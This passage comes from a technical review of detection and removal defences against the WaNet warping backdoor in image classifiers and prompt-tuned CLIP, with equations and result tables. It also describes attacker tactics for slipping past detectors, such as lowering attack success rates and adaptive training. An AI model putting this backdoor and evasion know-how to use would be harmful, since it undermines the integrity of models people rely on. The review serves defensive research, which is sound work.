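With a grid of four by four control points, $P$ has only 32 numbers, whereas Neural Cleanse must find 4,096 for a 32 by 32 colour image (1,024 for the mask and 3,072 for the pattern). Bilinear interpolation also lets the optimiser calculate how a small change in an offset affects each pixel. The defender would flag any label that an unusually weak warp could make the model predict. Noise mode might be less of an obstacle here than it is to Neural Cleanse, because it trains the network to reject jittered fields, and every candidate in this search is smooth. The search shares a drawback with Neural Cleanse, which is that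 the defender must guess the type of trigger. It would miss a patch, and probably also Flareon's field, which has a separate random offset at every pixel.

### Prompt-tuned CLIP models

CLIP classifies an image by turning it into a vector and comparing that vector with one for each class's text prompt. The version of prompt tuning in *CLIP-Inspector* trains a small two-layer network to adjust the prompts to suit each image, without changing CLIP's image and text encoders. A backdoor in this network changes the text vectors so that the target class becomes the best match, and barely changes the image vector.

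A defender therefore has little to find in the image encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* argues that FeatureRE and UNICORN would fail for this reason, but it does not run them. It compares its method with Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, which both look for triggers that alter few pixels, so the results don't show how the method compares with detectors designed for a wider range of triggers.

WaNet was a fairly strong attack in these experiments. Averaged over ten datasets, it succeeded on 92.5% of images from classes seen in tuning and 81.6% of images from unseen classes. On seen classes, the backdoored models classified 82.1% of clean images correctly, almost the same as the 82.2% for models without a backdoor. On unseen classes, they classified 66.6% correctly, compared with 70.3% for models without a backdoor.

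For each label $t$, the detector searches for one faint pattern $\delta$ to add to every image:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4/255}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\Big[l_t(x_i+\delta)-\max_{c\ne t}l_c(x_i+\delta)\Big],$$

where $l_c$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $c$. The pattern can cover the whole image but may change no pixel value by more than 4 on the 256-step scale. Subtracting the strongest rival label makes the optimiser concentrate on the one that stands in its way. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled photographs of unrelated subjects and takes only 32 steps per label.

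The detector then scores each label on how often its pattern works on held-out images and how low the loss was during the search. It flags the model if any label's combined score is at least two standard deviations above the average. The table gives the results for the ten WaNet models, which had 444 candidate labels in total.

| Method | Target labels found, out of 10 | Other labels flagged, out of 434 |
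|---|---|---|
| *CLIP-Inspector* | 8 | 1 |
| Pixel Backdoor | 2 | 11 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 35 |

Neural Cleanse did no better than chance. Picking 36 of the 444 labels at random would hit 0.8 of the ten targets on average.

Across all four attacks and the clean models, the new method judged 47 of 50 models correctly, which gives the headline figure of 94%. It detected 38 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. One of the two backdoored models it missed was the WaNet model for DTD, a collection of textures. The published counts imply that it flagged the WaNet model for EuroSAT, the satellite images, because of the wrong label. This still counts as a detection, but it would mislead anyone trying to repair the model.

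*CLIP-Inspector* attributes its failures to datasets whose classes are hard to tell apart. Another possible reason EuroSAT was difficult is that it has only ten classes. Among ten numbers, even an extreme outlier can be at most three standard deviations from the mean, so it can exceed a threshold of two by at most one standard deviation. The median-based index in Neural Cleanse does not have this limit.

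The method succeeds on WaNet without recovering the warp. A fixed pattern $\delta$ adds the same values to every image, so it cannot follow each image's edges as a warp does. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the pattern forced the target label on 73% of images for WaNet, compared with 99% for the blended trigger and 95% for BadCLIP, an attack that learns a faint additive pattern. But no other label in the WaNet model exceeded 23%, and the same label in a clean model reached only 8%, so the pattern still exposed the backdoor.

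Neural Cleanse also found a weak signal on this dataset. Its mask for the WaNet target measured 4,896, about half the 9,875 for the same label in the clean model. The mask shrank to 575 for the blended trigger. So the warp made the target label easier to force with a patch, but by much less than the blended trigger did.

*CLIP-Inspector* tests an adaptive attack that is very similar to WaNet's noise mode. The attack trains the model to return the target label for BadCLIP's exact pattern and the correct label for slightly perturbed versions, so that an approximate trigger is less likely to work. This lowered the attack's average success rate on seen classes from 99% to 64%. The paper counts eight of the ten models as detected. It excludes the one for the UCF101 dataset because the recovered pattern worked on fewer than half the images (31%), but it includes the one for DTD, where the figure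 was 32%. Applying the rule to both would reduce the count to seven.

The test conditions also favoured the defender. The detector examined at most 50 labels per model, and the true target was always among them. Scanning 50 labels took under an hour on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, so scanning all 1,000 ImageNet classes at that rate could take most of a day. That is probably acceptable for a one-off inspection before deployment.

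### Networks that read other networks' weights

A defender can also skip the search and train a classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored networks. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, using 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They made 200 networks with WaNet backdoors, 200 with BadNets patches and 200 with blended patches. Every backdoored network had a clean twin with the same random seed and training settings. They kept each pair in the same part of the data split, so a classifier could not succeed by recognising training settings it had seen before.

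Their method turns a network into a graph with a node for each channel and an edge for each connection between channels. It processes this graph once, then merges each layer into a single node. For these networks, merging reduces about 1.4 million edges to 50. The strongest version runs a graph transformer (a network in which distant nodes can exchange information directly) on the reduced graph. The table shows the results for distinguishing WaNet networks from clean ones. Recall is the share of backdoored networks that the classifier detected.

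| Classifier | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics of each layer | 0.997 | 89.4% |
| Full graph only | 0.553 | 56.6% |
| Full graph with a graph transformer | 0.578 | 74.8% |
| Full graph, then merged layers | 0.970 | 75.3% |
| Full graph, then merged layers with a graph transformer | 1.000 | 99.5% |

The first row shows that, for WaNet, summary statistics of each layer's weights separate the two groups almost perfectly without using a graph. This suggests that detecting WaNet does not require a view of larger structures in the network, although Kalogeropoulos and colleagues suggest that finding a backdoor does. The classifiers that look only at individual connections may simply have had too few examples to learn from.

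Even a classifier with scores this good can raise many false alarms when few models have backdoors. The simple classifier's accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 1% of clean models. If one in every 1,000 models in a public repository had a backdoor, the classifier would flag about 11 clean models for each backdoored one it caught.

A more serious reason for caution about WaNet is that Kalogeropoulos and colleagues may not have used the full attack. They describe warping and relabelling some of the training images and then training the network as usual, but they don't mention noise images. Nguyen and Tran's ablation showed that leaving these out can change what a network learns, so the classifiers may have detected traces that the full attack doesn't leave. The poisoning rates were also high, ranging from 5% to 50% with an expected average of 27.5%, compared with 10% in the original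 attack. More poisoned images might well leave a clearer mark on the weights.

The classifiers were also tested on the same attacks, architecture and dataset they were trained on. A defender who downloads a different type of model would first have to train a new collection of clean and backdoored networks. Trigger inversion needs only the suspect model and some images.

### Backdoors that fire less often

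Detectors based on trigger inversion depend on the trigger working reliably. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, tested what happens when an attacker deliberately makes it less reliable. They ran four detectors on clean models, ordinary backdoored models and backdoored models with a lowered attack success rate. The detectors were Neural Cleanse, STRIP, FreeEagle and DeBackdoor. FreeEagle looks for a label with unusually strong links to the other classes inside the network, and DeBackdoor searches a broad range of possible triggers for one that consistently forces a label.

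All four detectors caught ordinary backdoors with patch and blended triggers but classified the weakened ones as clean. For example, FreeEagle's anomaly score on CIFAR-10 fell from 2.511 to 0.219, below the threshold of 1.

For WaNet, the main comparison covers only DeBackdoor, which correctly identified the ordinary WaNet model on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but missed the weakened version on all three. Its success on the ordinary model is encouraging, because it means a trigger search can find a warp when the search is broad enough. The results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP add little about warps, since both already miss WaNet at full strength.

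DeBackdoor's score approximates the success rate of the best trigger its search can find. In their main text, Riaz and Yu give this score for other triggers but list the WaNet models only as caught or missed, leaving the detailed results to an appendix.

| Dataset | Clean model | Ordinary backdoor | Weakened backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
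| GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

The weakened models still score higher than the clean ones on every dataset, so a lower threshold would catch them in this table. But the table has only one clean score per dataset, and to set that threshold a defender would need to know how much scores vary among clean models. A difference of 0.05 could easily fall within that range.

A weaker trigger is also less useful to the attacker, though perhaps not by as much as the success rate suggests. Riaz and Yu point out that an attacker may need only one image to work, while a defender has to judge the model by its average behaviour. They also measured how much extra adversarial perturbation was needed to reach the target label. Triggered images that had failed on a weakened model needed about two optimisation steps, while clean images on a clean model needed about 30. They interpret this as a remaining bias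 towards the target label. But the comparison changes both the images and the model, so some of the difference could come from an effect the trigger would have on any network. Running triggered images through the clean model would have measured that effect.

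## Can a defender who trains the model catch warped training images?

Only someone who has the training images can filter them or change how a network learns from them. A customer who receives a finished WaNet model can do neither, so these defences don't apply to the attack as Nguyen and Tran present it. They apply when the victim trains a network on a dataset that already contains warped images.

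WaNet can realistically be used against a defender who trains the model. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that WaNet changes only the images and labels, not the loss function, training schedule or architecture. They rebuilt it as a poison-only attack, which succeeded on 98.64% of triggered images with 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

### Looking for outliers in the training set

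Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, starts by training a network on the suspect data. For all the images with one label, say "airplane", it computes the latent representations $h_i$ and subtracts their mean $\bar h$. It then finds the top singular direction $v$, along which these vectors vary most, and gives each image the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

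Suppose a share $p$ of the images labelled "airplane" are poisoned, and their representations differ from those of real airplanes by a vector $d$ on average. If both groups have the same variance $\sigma^2$ along $d$, the variance of the mixture in that direction is

$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

When $d$ is long enough, the variance along $d$ exceeds the variance in every other direction, so $v$ points along $d$. With $p = 0.19$, the poisoned images lie on average $0.81\lVert d\rVert$ from the overall mean and the real airplanes $0.19\lVert d\rVert$, so the poisoned images tend to get much higher scores.

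Activation clustering, from 2019, also works one label at a time. It sorts the representations into two clusters and treats an unusually small one as suspicious. The method assumes that a network labels real airplanes and triggered ships "airplane" for different reasons, and that its activations reflect the difference.

Nguyen and Tran tested spectral signatures on WaNet, although the defence falls outside their threat model. For 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, they plotted how strongly each image's representation correlated with the top singular direction. The two histograms overlapped so much that they call the groups "completely inseparable". They tentatively suggest that in older attacks a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger and dominate the representations. Their pruning experiments found no such neurons in WaNet.

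Huang and colleagues tested both methods on their poison-only version, in which 2,500 warped images had the target label. The table shows the accuracy and ASR, in percent, of new networks they trained on the remaining images.

| Filter | Images removed | Warped images left | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,500 | 94.29 | 98.64 |
| Spectral signatures, 750 per class | 7,500 | 2,500 | 92.69 | 98.13 |
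| Spectral signatures, 1,500 per class | 15,000 | 2,400 | 91.92 | 99.00 |
| Activation clustering | 4,454 | Apparently all | 84.60 | 99.02 |

The paper lists 5,000 warped images remaining after activation clustering, twice as many as a 5% poisoning rate allows, but the ASR suggests that the filter removed few or none. The filter also lowered clean accuracy by almost ten percentage points. It did remove every poisoned BadNets image. Spectral signatures removed up to half of the poisoned BadNets images, but the rest kept the ASR at nearly 100%, so that method's weakness is not specific to warps.

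Spectral signatures did worse than chance. About a third of the images with the target label were warped, so removing 750 images with that label at random would have caught around 250 warped ones, whereas spectral signatures caught none. In this experiment the warped images had *lower* scores than the clean ones, meaning they lay closer to the middle of the class along the top direction.

Noise mode may have contributed to this, because it slightly distorted about 1,000 genuine members of the target class. If the network represented those images unusually, they would take up places among the outliers. Alternatively, training may pack the warped images into a tight group near the mean. Running the filters with noise mode off would help distinguish these explanations, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

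### Do warped images stand out in latent space?

A later paper, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, seems to contradict Nguyen and Tran. In it, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce an attack called Grond, which spreads a backdoor over many neurons to make it harder to remove. They argue that WaNet hides its trigger in the pixels but leaves "significant separability in the feature space", that is, among the latent representations. They also suggest that invisible triggers can stand out more there than visible ones, because the network has to rely on more influential features when the pixels change so little.

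For the claim about WaNet, Xu, Liu and colleagues cite FeatureRE, the trigger inversion method that searches for a small group of activations with nearly constant values, and refer to figures of their own. They also analyse the network with a score called TAC, which measures how much each channel reacts to the trigger:

$$\text{TAC}_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big\lVert a_k(x_i)-a_k(B(x_i))\big\rVert_2,$$

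where $a_k(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ for image $x$. Across 512 channels, the backdoored networks had much higher values than clean ones.

TAC compares an image with its own warped copy, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't compute it. Filtering a dataset also requires a different comparison. If a network labels a ship "ship" and the warped ship "airplane", some of its activations must differ between the two images. But a defender cleaning a dataset needs to know whether the warped ship's activations differ from those of a real airplane, since both images have the label "airplane".

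Spectral signatures do make that comparison, but only along one direction, and groups that overlap completely in that direction can be easy to separate in another. Suppose the representations had two coordinates. Along the first, both groups have the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. Along the second, both have a standard deviation of 1, but the warped images are shifted by 5. With Nguyen and Tran's proportions, the variance is 100 along the first coordinate and about $1 + 0.154 \times 25 = 4.8$ along the second. The top singular direction is therefore the first coordinate, where the histograms are identical. If both groups followed bell curves, a cut halfway between their means on the second coordinate would classify over 99% of the images correctly.

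The measurements are therefore compatible, because WaNet can lack a spectral signature and still leave a distinctive pattern elsewhere in the activations. The explanations are harder to reconcile. Nguyen and Tran say that no small group of neurons dominates the backdoor, whereas Xu, Liu and colleagues find prominent backdoor neurons in WaNet and report that four pruning methods cut its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99% to below 5%. The later experiments used half the original poisoning rate, so the networks weren't the same, but their results still make Nguyen and Tran's explanation look doubtful.

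Plots of latent space can't settle the matter either. Huang and colleagues used t-SNE, which flattens long vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, and found that BadNets images formed their own cluster. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, made the same kind of plot for BadNets on CIFAR-10, also with an 18-layer residual network trained from scratch, but describe the poisoned and clean images as highly entangled. Because the two groups got opposite results for the simplest trigger, a claim that WaNet is "separable" means little unless it specifies the layer, the stage of training and the measure.

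### Learning the images before the labels

Huang and colleagues' own defence, decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD), delays using labels because the false label ties the warp to the target class. It doesn't rely on poisoned images standing out in an ordinary network.

In the first stage, the network learns representations with no labels at all. The program makes two randomly altered versions of each image by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours. The network learns to give the two versions similar vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ by minimising

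$$-\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum covers the other altered images in the batch. A warped ship still looks like a ship, so its vector should end up near those of other ships.

The second stage freezes these representations and trains only the final layers, using the labels. A warped image of a ship labelled "airplane" has a representation close to those of thousands of images labelled "ship", so the classifier tends to predict "ship" and the loss on that image stays high. DBD then keeps all the images, but only the labels of the half with the lowest loss. The third stage trains the whole network on both halves, and the network predicts the missing labels during training.

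On CIFAR-10, the 25,000 images that kept their labels included only 38 warped images with the attacker's label. A random half would have contained about 1,250. The next table gives the final results against WaNet, in percentages.

| Dataset | Noise mode | Clean accuracy, no defence | ASR, no defence | Clean accuracy, DBD | ASR, DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | On | 94.29 | 98.64 | 91.20 | 0.39 |
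| ImageNet, 30 classes | Off | 80.98 | 96.22 | 82.05 | 0.33 |
| VGGFace2 (faces), 30 classes | Off | 91.41 | 98.75 | 89.32 | 0.00 |

The CIFAR-10 result shows that noise mode doesn't defeat DBD. This makes sense because DBD looks for labels that don't match the image, and noise images are labelled correctly. They may even help DBD by giving the classifier examples of distorted ships labelled "ship".

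Huang and colleagues also tested partial versions of the method on CIFAR-10. With first-stage representations learned from labels, the ASR stayed at 98.40%. With label-free representations and a simple classifier on top, it fell to 9.48%, but clean accuracy was only 80.29%. Most of the protection therefore comes from the label-free first stage, and the later stages recover the lost accuracy and remove most of the remaining backdoor.

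DBD was compared with differentially private training, which limits how much any single image can influence the network and adds random noise to the updates. At its best setting on CIFAR-10, differentially private training left WaNet with an ASR of 39.78% and reduced clean accuracy to 52.13%. Limiting each image's influence is poorly suited to stopping an attack that uses thousands of images to train the same behaviour into the network.

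### Catching what the network learns first

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), from 2021, uses the *speed* of learning. A trigger shared by thousands of images is often easier to learn than the many shapes of a real airplane, so the loss on poisoned images should drop first. ABL makes this difference more visible by holding each image's loss $\ell$ near a threshold $\gamma$, which amounts to minimising

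$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell.$$

Training proceeds as usual while an image's loss is above the threshold, but once the loss drops below it, the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. The loss on images that are easy enough to learn falls below the threshold anyway, and ABL sets aside the images with the lowest loss as probably poisoned. It then trains the network to unlearn the link between these images and their labels.

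Noise mode should weaken this signal. It makes easy cues such as blur unreliable, so the model has to tell a smooth warp from a jittered one, which probably takes longer to learn. By then the model may also have learned many clean images, and ABL would set aside some of those instead of warped ones.

Zhu and colleagues also rely on early learning, but they add a shallow side branch, the decoy shortcut, to learn the backdoor in place of the main network. The branch runs from the input straight to the final classifier. It learns simple patterns such as triggers quickly, while the deeper main network is better at learning objects. After training, the defender deletes the branch, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

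During training, the prediction is a weighted average of the two branches' outputs, $P_o$ from the main network and $P_h$ from the shortcut:

$$P(x)=w_oP_o(x)+w_hP_h(x),\qquad w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h=1-w_o.$$

Here $E$ is the entropy of a branch's prediction, so the *less* confident branch gets more weight. If the shortcut's entropy is 0.1 and the main network's is 0.9, the main network gets 90% of the weight. The main network can then learn clean images that the shortcut learned first.

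The weighting alone would also let the main network learn the backdoor, so Zhu and colleagues add four terms to the loss. Two push the branches towards different representations and predictions. A third keeps each branch's representations away from the other branch's average for the same label, taken from the previous pass over the data. The fourth keeps the shortcut's representations close to its own average.

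They tested the method on WaNet at a 10% poisoning rate and reran ABL and DBD for comparison. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), both in percent.

| Dataset and network | No defence | ABL | DBD | Decoy shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.21 / 95.84 | 80.78 / 19.93 | 89.13 / 0.11 | 92.82 / 1.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.26 / 94.29 | 59.46 / 1.53 | 62.38 / 96.07 | 74.83 / 0.00 |
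| GTSRB, WRN-16-1 | 94.61 / 89.41 | 93.60 / 76.11 | – | 96.25 / 0.00 |

ABL's results on CIFAR-10 fit the idea that noise mode slows learning of the warp, since ABL cut the ASR of BadNets, which has no noise mode, to 0.70%. But noise mode can't be the only reason attacks survive ABL. On GTSRB, ABL also left the blended trigger with an ASR of 39.98% and SIG with 100%, and neither attack uses noise mode.

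On CIFAR-100, ABL did stop the backdoor, perhaps because there were so many poisoned images. Each class has only 500 training images, so the 5,000 poisoned ones outnumbered the target class's real images by about ten to one. This would have made the warp a much stronger training signal than any object with that label. However, ABL also reduced clean accuracy by nearly 15 points.

The same imbalance may have weakened DBD, whose ASR on CIFAR-100 was no lower than with no defence. DBD assumes that poisoned images have a high loss in the second stage. But when a representation contains little information about the object, the classifier relies on how common each label is. About 10.9% of the images had the target label and 0.9% had each of the others, which gives a loss of about 2.2 for a poisoned image and 4.7 for a clean one. Among these hard images, DBD would therefore trust the poisoned ones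 more. This is only part of an explanation, because DBD reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.21% on the same dataset. Random cropping often cuts off a small patch, whereas a warp or a blended picture covers the whole image, and DBD also failed to stop the blended trigger.

The decoy shortcut has the most consistent results in the table, but not the best on every line. V&B, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, did better against WaNet on CIFAR-10, with 94.05% clean accuracy and an ASR of 0.54%. On CIFAR-100, however, V&B left the ASR at 80.58%. The decoy method also adds little training time. It took 1,332 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,052 for normal training and 13,691 for DBD.

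A bigger concern is how much depends on the size of the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with the smaller WRN-16-1 network:

| Shortcut | ASR, BadNets | ASR, WaNet |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.00% | 81.71% |
| Two blocks (default) | 0.00% | 1.33% |
| Two blocks without attention | 0.00% | 81.41% |
| Three blocks | 0.00% | 80.41% |

The attention layer helps the shortcut concentrate on informative parts of the image. The shortcut must be strong enough to learn the warp in time, but if it is too strong, it becomes confident early and the weighting lets the main network learn from the poisoned images. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty with WaNet to its complex trigger and its noise mode, which they say makes the shortcut take more epochs to learn the backdoor. They did not train with noise mode off, so its contribution is unknown. The input-aware attack, which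 has a similar mode, was just as sensitive to the size of the shortcut. The defence also depended on its extra loss terms, since removing either of the last two left WaNet with an ASR of about 84%.

Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with the default size, one block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution, and adjusting it when a new attack appears. A defender can't easily adjust the size, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. But the default worked on WaNet for all three combinations in the table, which is better evidence for it than the single setting in the size experiment.

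Both groups considered attackers who know about the defence. Huang and colleagues optimised a trigger to make poisoned images cluster even without labels, but DBD held the attack's ASR to 1.02%. Zhu and colleagues tried three kinds of optimised noise, and the most successful reached an ASR of 1.90%. Neither group tested an attacker who used a warp or who adjusted noise mode to make the backdoor slower to learn.

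A low ASR also doesn't mean that the network recognises warped images correctly. The decoy method pushes the main network away from the shortcut's answer, but not necessarily towards the right one. In one BadNets example, the shortcut gave a poisoned image the target label, and the main network gave it a different wrong label with almost complete certainty. If the same happens with WaNet, a warped stop sign could still be misread as a sign other than the attacker's target after the defender deletes the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues report no robust accuracy, so it isn't clear how often this happens. DBD seems more likely to recognise warped images correctly because its first stage puts a warped image near others that show the same object, but Huang and colleagues also measured only clean accuracy and ASR.

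## Can the backdoor be removed from a trained model?

A customer who suspects that a network has a backdoor, but has no clean network to replace it with, can try to repair it by changing its weights until the trigger stops working. This usually takes a small set of clean images and far less computing than training from scratch. The first repair method tried on WaNet failed. In later tests, several methods cut the warp's ASR from about 99% to below 2% on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the training data. But a low ASR doesn't prove that the target label is now as hard to force as in a clean network, or that warped images get their correct labels back.

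### Removing inactive neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a repair method on the observation that networks have spare capacity. In the backdoored networks they examined, some neurons were nearly inactive on clean images but became active on triggered ones. Their pruning step runs clean images through the network and records the average activation of each neuron (here, a whole output channel) in the last convolutional layer. It then removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images has fallen by more than a set amount.

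Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first neurons removed responded to neither clean nor triggered images, so nothing changed. The next responded only to the trigger, so the attack success rate (ASR) dropped while clean accuracy held steady. The last were needed to classify clean images, so clean accuracy fell too. When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at a 4% loss in clean accuracy, ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor, from 77% to 13% for a speech backdoor and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign backdoor. They had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before ASR fell sharply.

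WaNet showed no such middle phase. Nguyen and Tran pruned their networks in the same way and plotted clean accuracy and ASR against the number of neurons removed. On all four datasets, clean accuracy was never considerably higher than ASR at any level of pruning. Pruning enough neurons to disable the backdoor would therefore also have ruined the classifier. (On CelebA, clean accuracy was already well below ASR before any pruning, at 79% against 99%.) The all-to-all networks gave the same result, which is less surprising because they must still recognise the object for the attack to succeed.

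### Do the backdoor and the classifier share neurons?

A model backdoored with WaNet seems to use the same neurons for clean images and for the backdoor. This is plausible because a neuron that responds to slightly displaced edges probably responds to ordinary edges too, whereas a white square in the corner can be detected by a separate neuron.

Nguyen and Tran also claim that no small group of neurons dominates the backdoor. The pruning test can't support this claim, because it ranks neurons only by how active they are on clean images. Suppose one neuron's average activation rises from 0 on clean images to 5 on triggered ones, and another's rises from 2 to 7. Both react equally strongly to the trigger, but pruning removes the first almost immediately and may never remove the second.

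Later results, including the pruning tests in the Grond experiments, suggest that the problem was how the neurons were ranked. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, tried adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which ranks neurons by their sensitivity to changes in the weights. It cut ASR from 99.59% to 1.48% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. At least in this case, the network could classify clean images without the neurons that the backdoor depended on.

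### Pruning, then fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues anticipated that an attacker could put clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons, and they built such an attack themselves. To counter it, they followed pruning with fine-tuning, which means training the network a little longer on clean images. Training changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to how active the neuron is, so fine-tuning hardly changes a neuron that is inactive on clean images, and pruning has to remove it. A neuron that serves both purposes survives pruning, but clean images activate it, so fine-tuning can alter it. In some cases the combination reduced the attack success rate to 0% with a 0.4% loss in clean accuracy.

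Nguyen and Tran describe and plot only the pruning step, not the fine-tuning that follows it. Iwahana and colleagues did both, removing 20% of the neurons and then fine-tuning for 50 epochs (passes over the data) on 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. WaNet's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.59% to 0.79%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.41% to 93.35%. In the same test, a BadNets backdoor kept an ASR of 100%.

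This is the opposite of what the history of the two attacks would suggest. The reason may be that the warp backdoor shares neurons with normal classification. If it relies on neurons that detect ordinary edges, every clean image used in fine-tuning changes them. The BadNets trigger in these experiments was a picture of a sunflower, and clean images would do little to change a neuron that responds only to that picture.

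Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, however. Iwahana and colleagues also pruned the same WaNet network in two other ways, then fine-tuned with identical settings, and were left with ASRs of 20.22% and 83.56%. Either the choice of what to prune matters a great deal, or results vary widely between runs. They report only one figure per setting and no result for fine-tuning without pruning, so we can't tell which.

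The networks may also differ from Nguyen and Tran's. Iwahana and colleagues take their attack settings from a public code repository and don't mention noise mode. If they trained without it, the backdoor may have been easier to remove.

### Learning from a cleaner copy

Neural attention distillation (NAD), introduced by Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, uses fine-tuning twice. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on clean images and calls it the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same images while also imitating the teacher's attention maps, which show where in the image a layer's activations are strong. If $F_c$ is the activation map of channel $c$, the attention map is

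$$A(F)=\sum_c |F_c|^2,$$

and the student minimises

$$\ell\big(f_S(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_l\left\lVert\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\lVert A(F_T^l)\rVert}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\lVert A(F_S^l)\rVert}\right\rVert,$$

where $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, $l$ runs over groups of layers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the imitation. Squaring the activations gives more weight to the strongest ones, where a backdoor's influence should be most visible.

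Li and colleagues tested NAD on six attacks, not including WaNet, using 5% of the training data. The average ASR fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for fine-tuning alone and 67.00% for Fine-Pruning. Clean accuracy dropped by 2.7 percentage points. They chose $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea by having the student also copy the relations between different attention maps.

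*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested NAD against WaNet on CIFAR-10 and reports an ASR of 10.37% after repair, close to the 10% or so that a clean model scored in the same experiments. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack was poor to begin with. The paper lists an ASR of only 60.29% for this type of network at a 10% poisoning rate. The teacher was also a clean model trained on the entire unpoisoned dataset, and a defender who had such a model could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy after the repair.

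### Preparing for the worst change

Four other repairs instead look for a small change that does the most damage to the network, and then make the network withstand it. Some of them make this change to the weights, and others make it to the image.

ANP, from 2021, changes the weights. It gives each neuron $k$ a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solves

$$\min_m\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w\big)\Big],$$

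where $L$ is the loss on clean images. The inner maximisation strengthens or weakens each neuron by up to $\epsilon$ to cause as many mistakes as possible. In a backdoored network, amplifying the backdoor neurons sends clean images to the target label, so the outer minimisation lowers the masks of those neurons. ANP then removes every neuron whose mask is below a threshold. This should suit WaNet, since amplification had that effect in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

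FT-SAM, from 2023, also considers changes to the weights but removes nothing. It fine-tunes with sharpness-aware minimisation:

$$\min_w\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\rho}L(w+v).$$

A backdoored network usually has a low loss on clean images already, so ordinary fine-tuning barely changes its weights. FT-SAM also trains for a low loss at nearby weights, which tends to shrink the large weights that backdoors often depend on.

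I-BAU, published in 2022, changes the image. It searches for one perturbation $\delta$ that causes mistakes on many clean images at once, and trains the network to give those images their correct labels anyway:

$$\min_w\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\frac1N\sum_i\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

When I-BAU updates the weights, it also accounts for the resulting change in the worst perturbation. Iwahana and colleagues don't include I-BAU in their comparison, but they do include SAU, a closely related method from 2023.

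Any network has adversarial examples, and most have nothing to do with a backdoor. SAU keeps a copy of the original backdoored network and looks for perturbed images that both this copy and the network under repair misclassify in the same way, because these shared mistakes are the most likely to come from the backdoor. It then trains the network under repair to classify these images correctly, or at least differently from the original.

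None of these methods requires knowing what the trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse missed WaNet because it had to find a small patch that could force the target label. Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP and FT-SAM work with clean images and the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. Any trigger, whether a patch or a warp, has to act through those weights. I-BAU and SAU do search for pixel changes, but these only have to exploit the same weakness as the warp, as the fixed pattern in *CLIP-Inspector* did, not reproduce it.

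### Reconstructing the change inside the network

Iwahana and colleagues propose a method that estimates how the trigger changes the latent representation, the vector $h$ that reaches the network's last layer. Measuring this trigger-activated change (the TAC of the Grond experiments) requires the trigger, so they calculate a substitute from clean images.

For every class $k$, they look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that would move *all* the clean images into that class if one added it to their representations:

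$$\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(w_k-w_j)^\top(h_i+s_k)\ge0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k.$$

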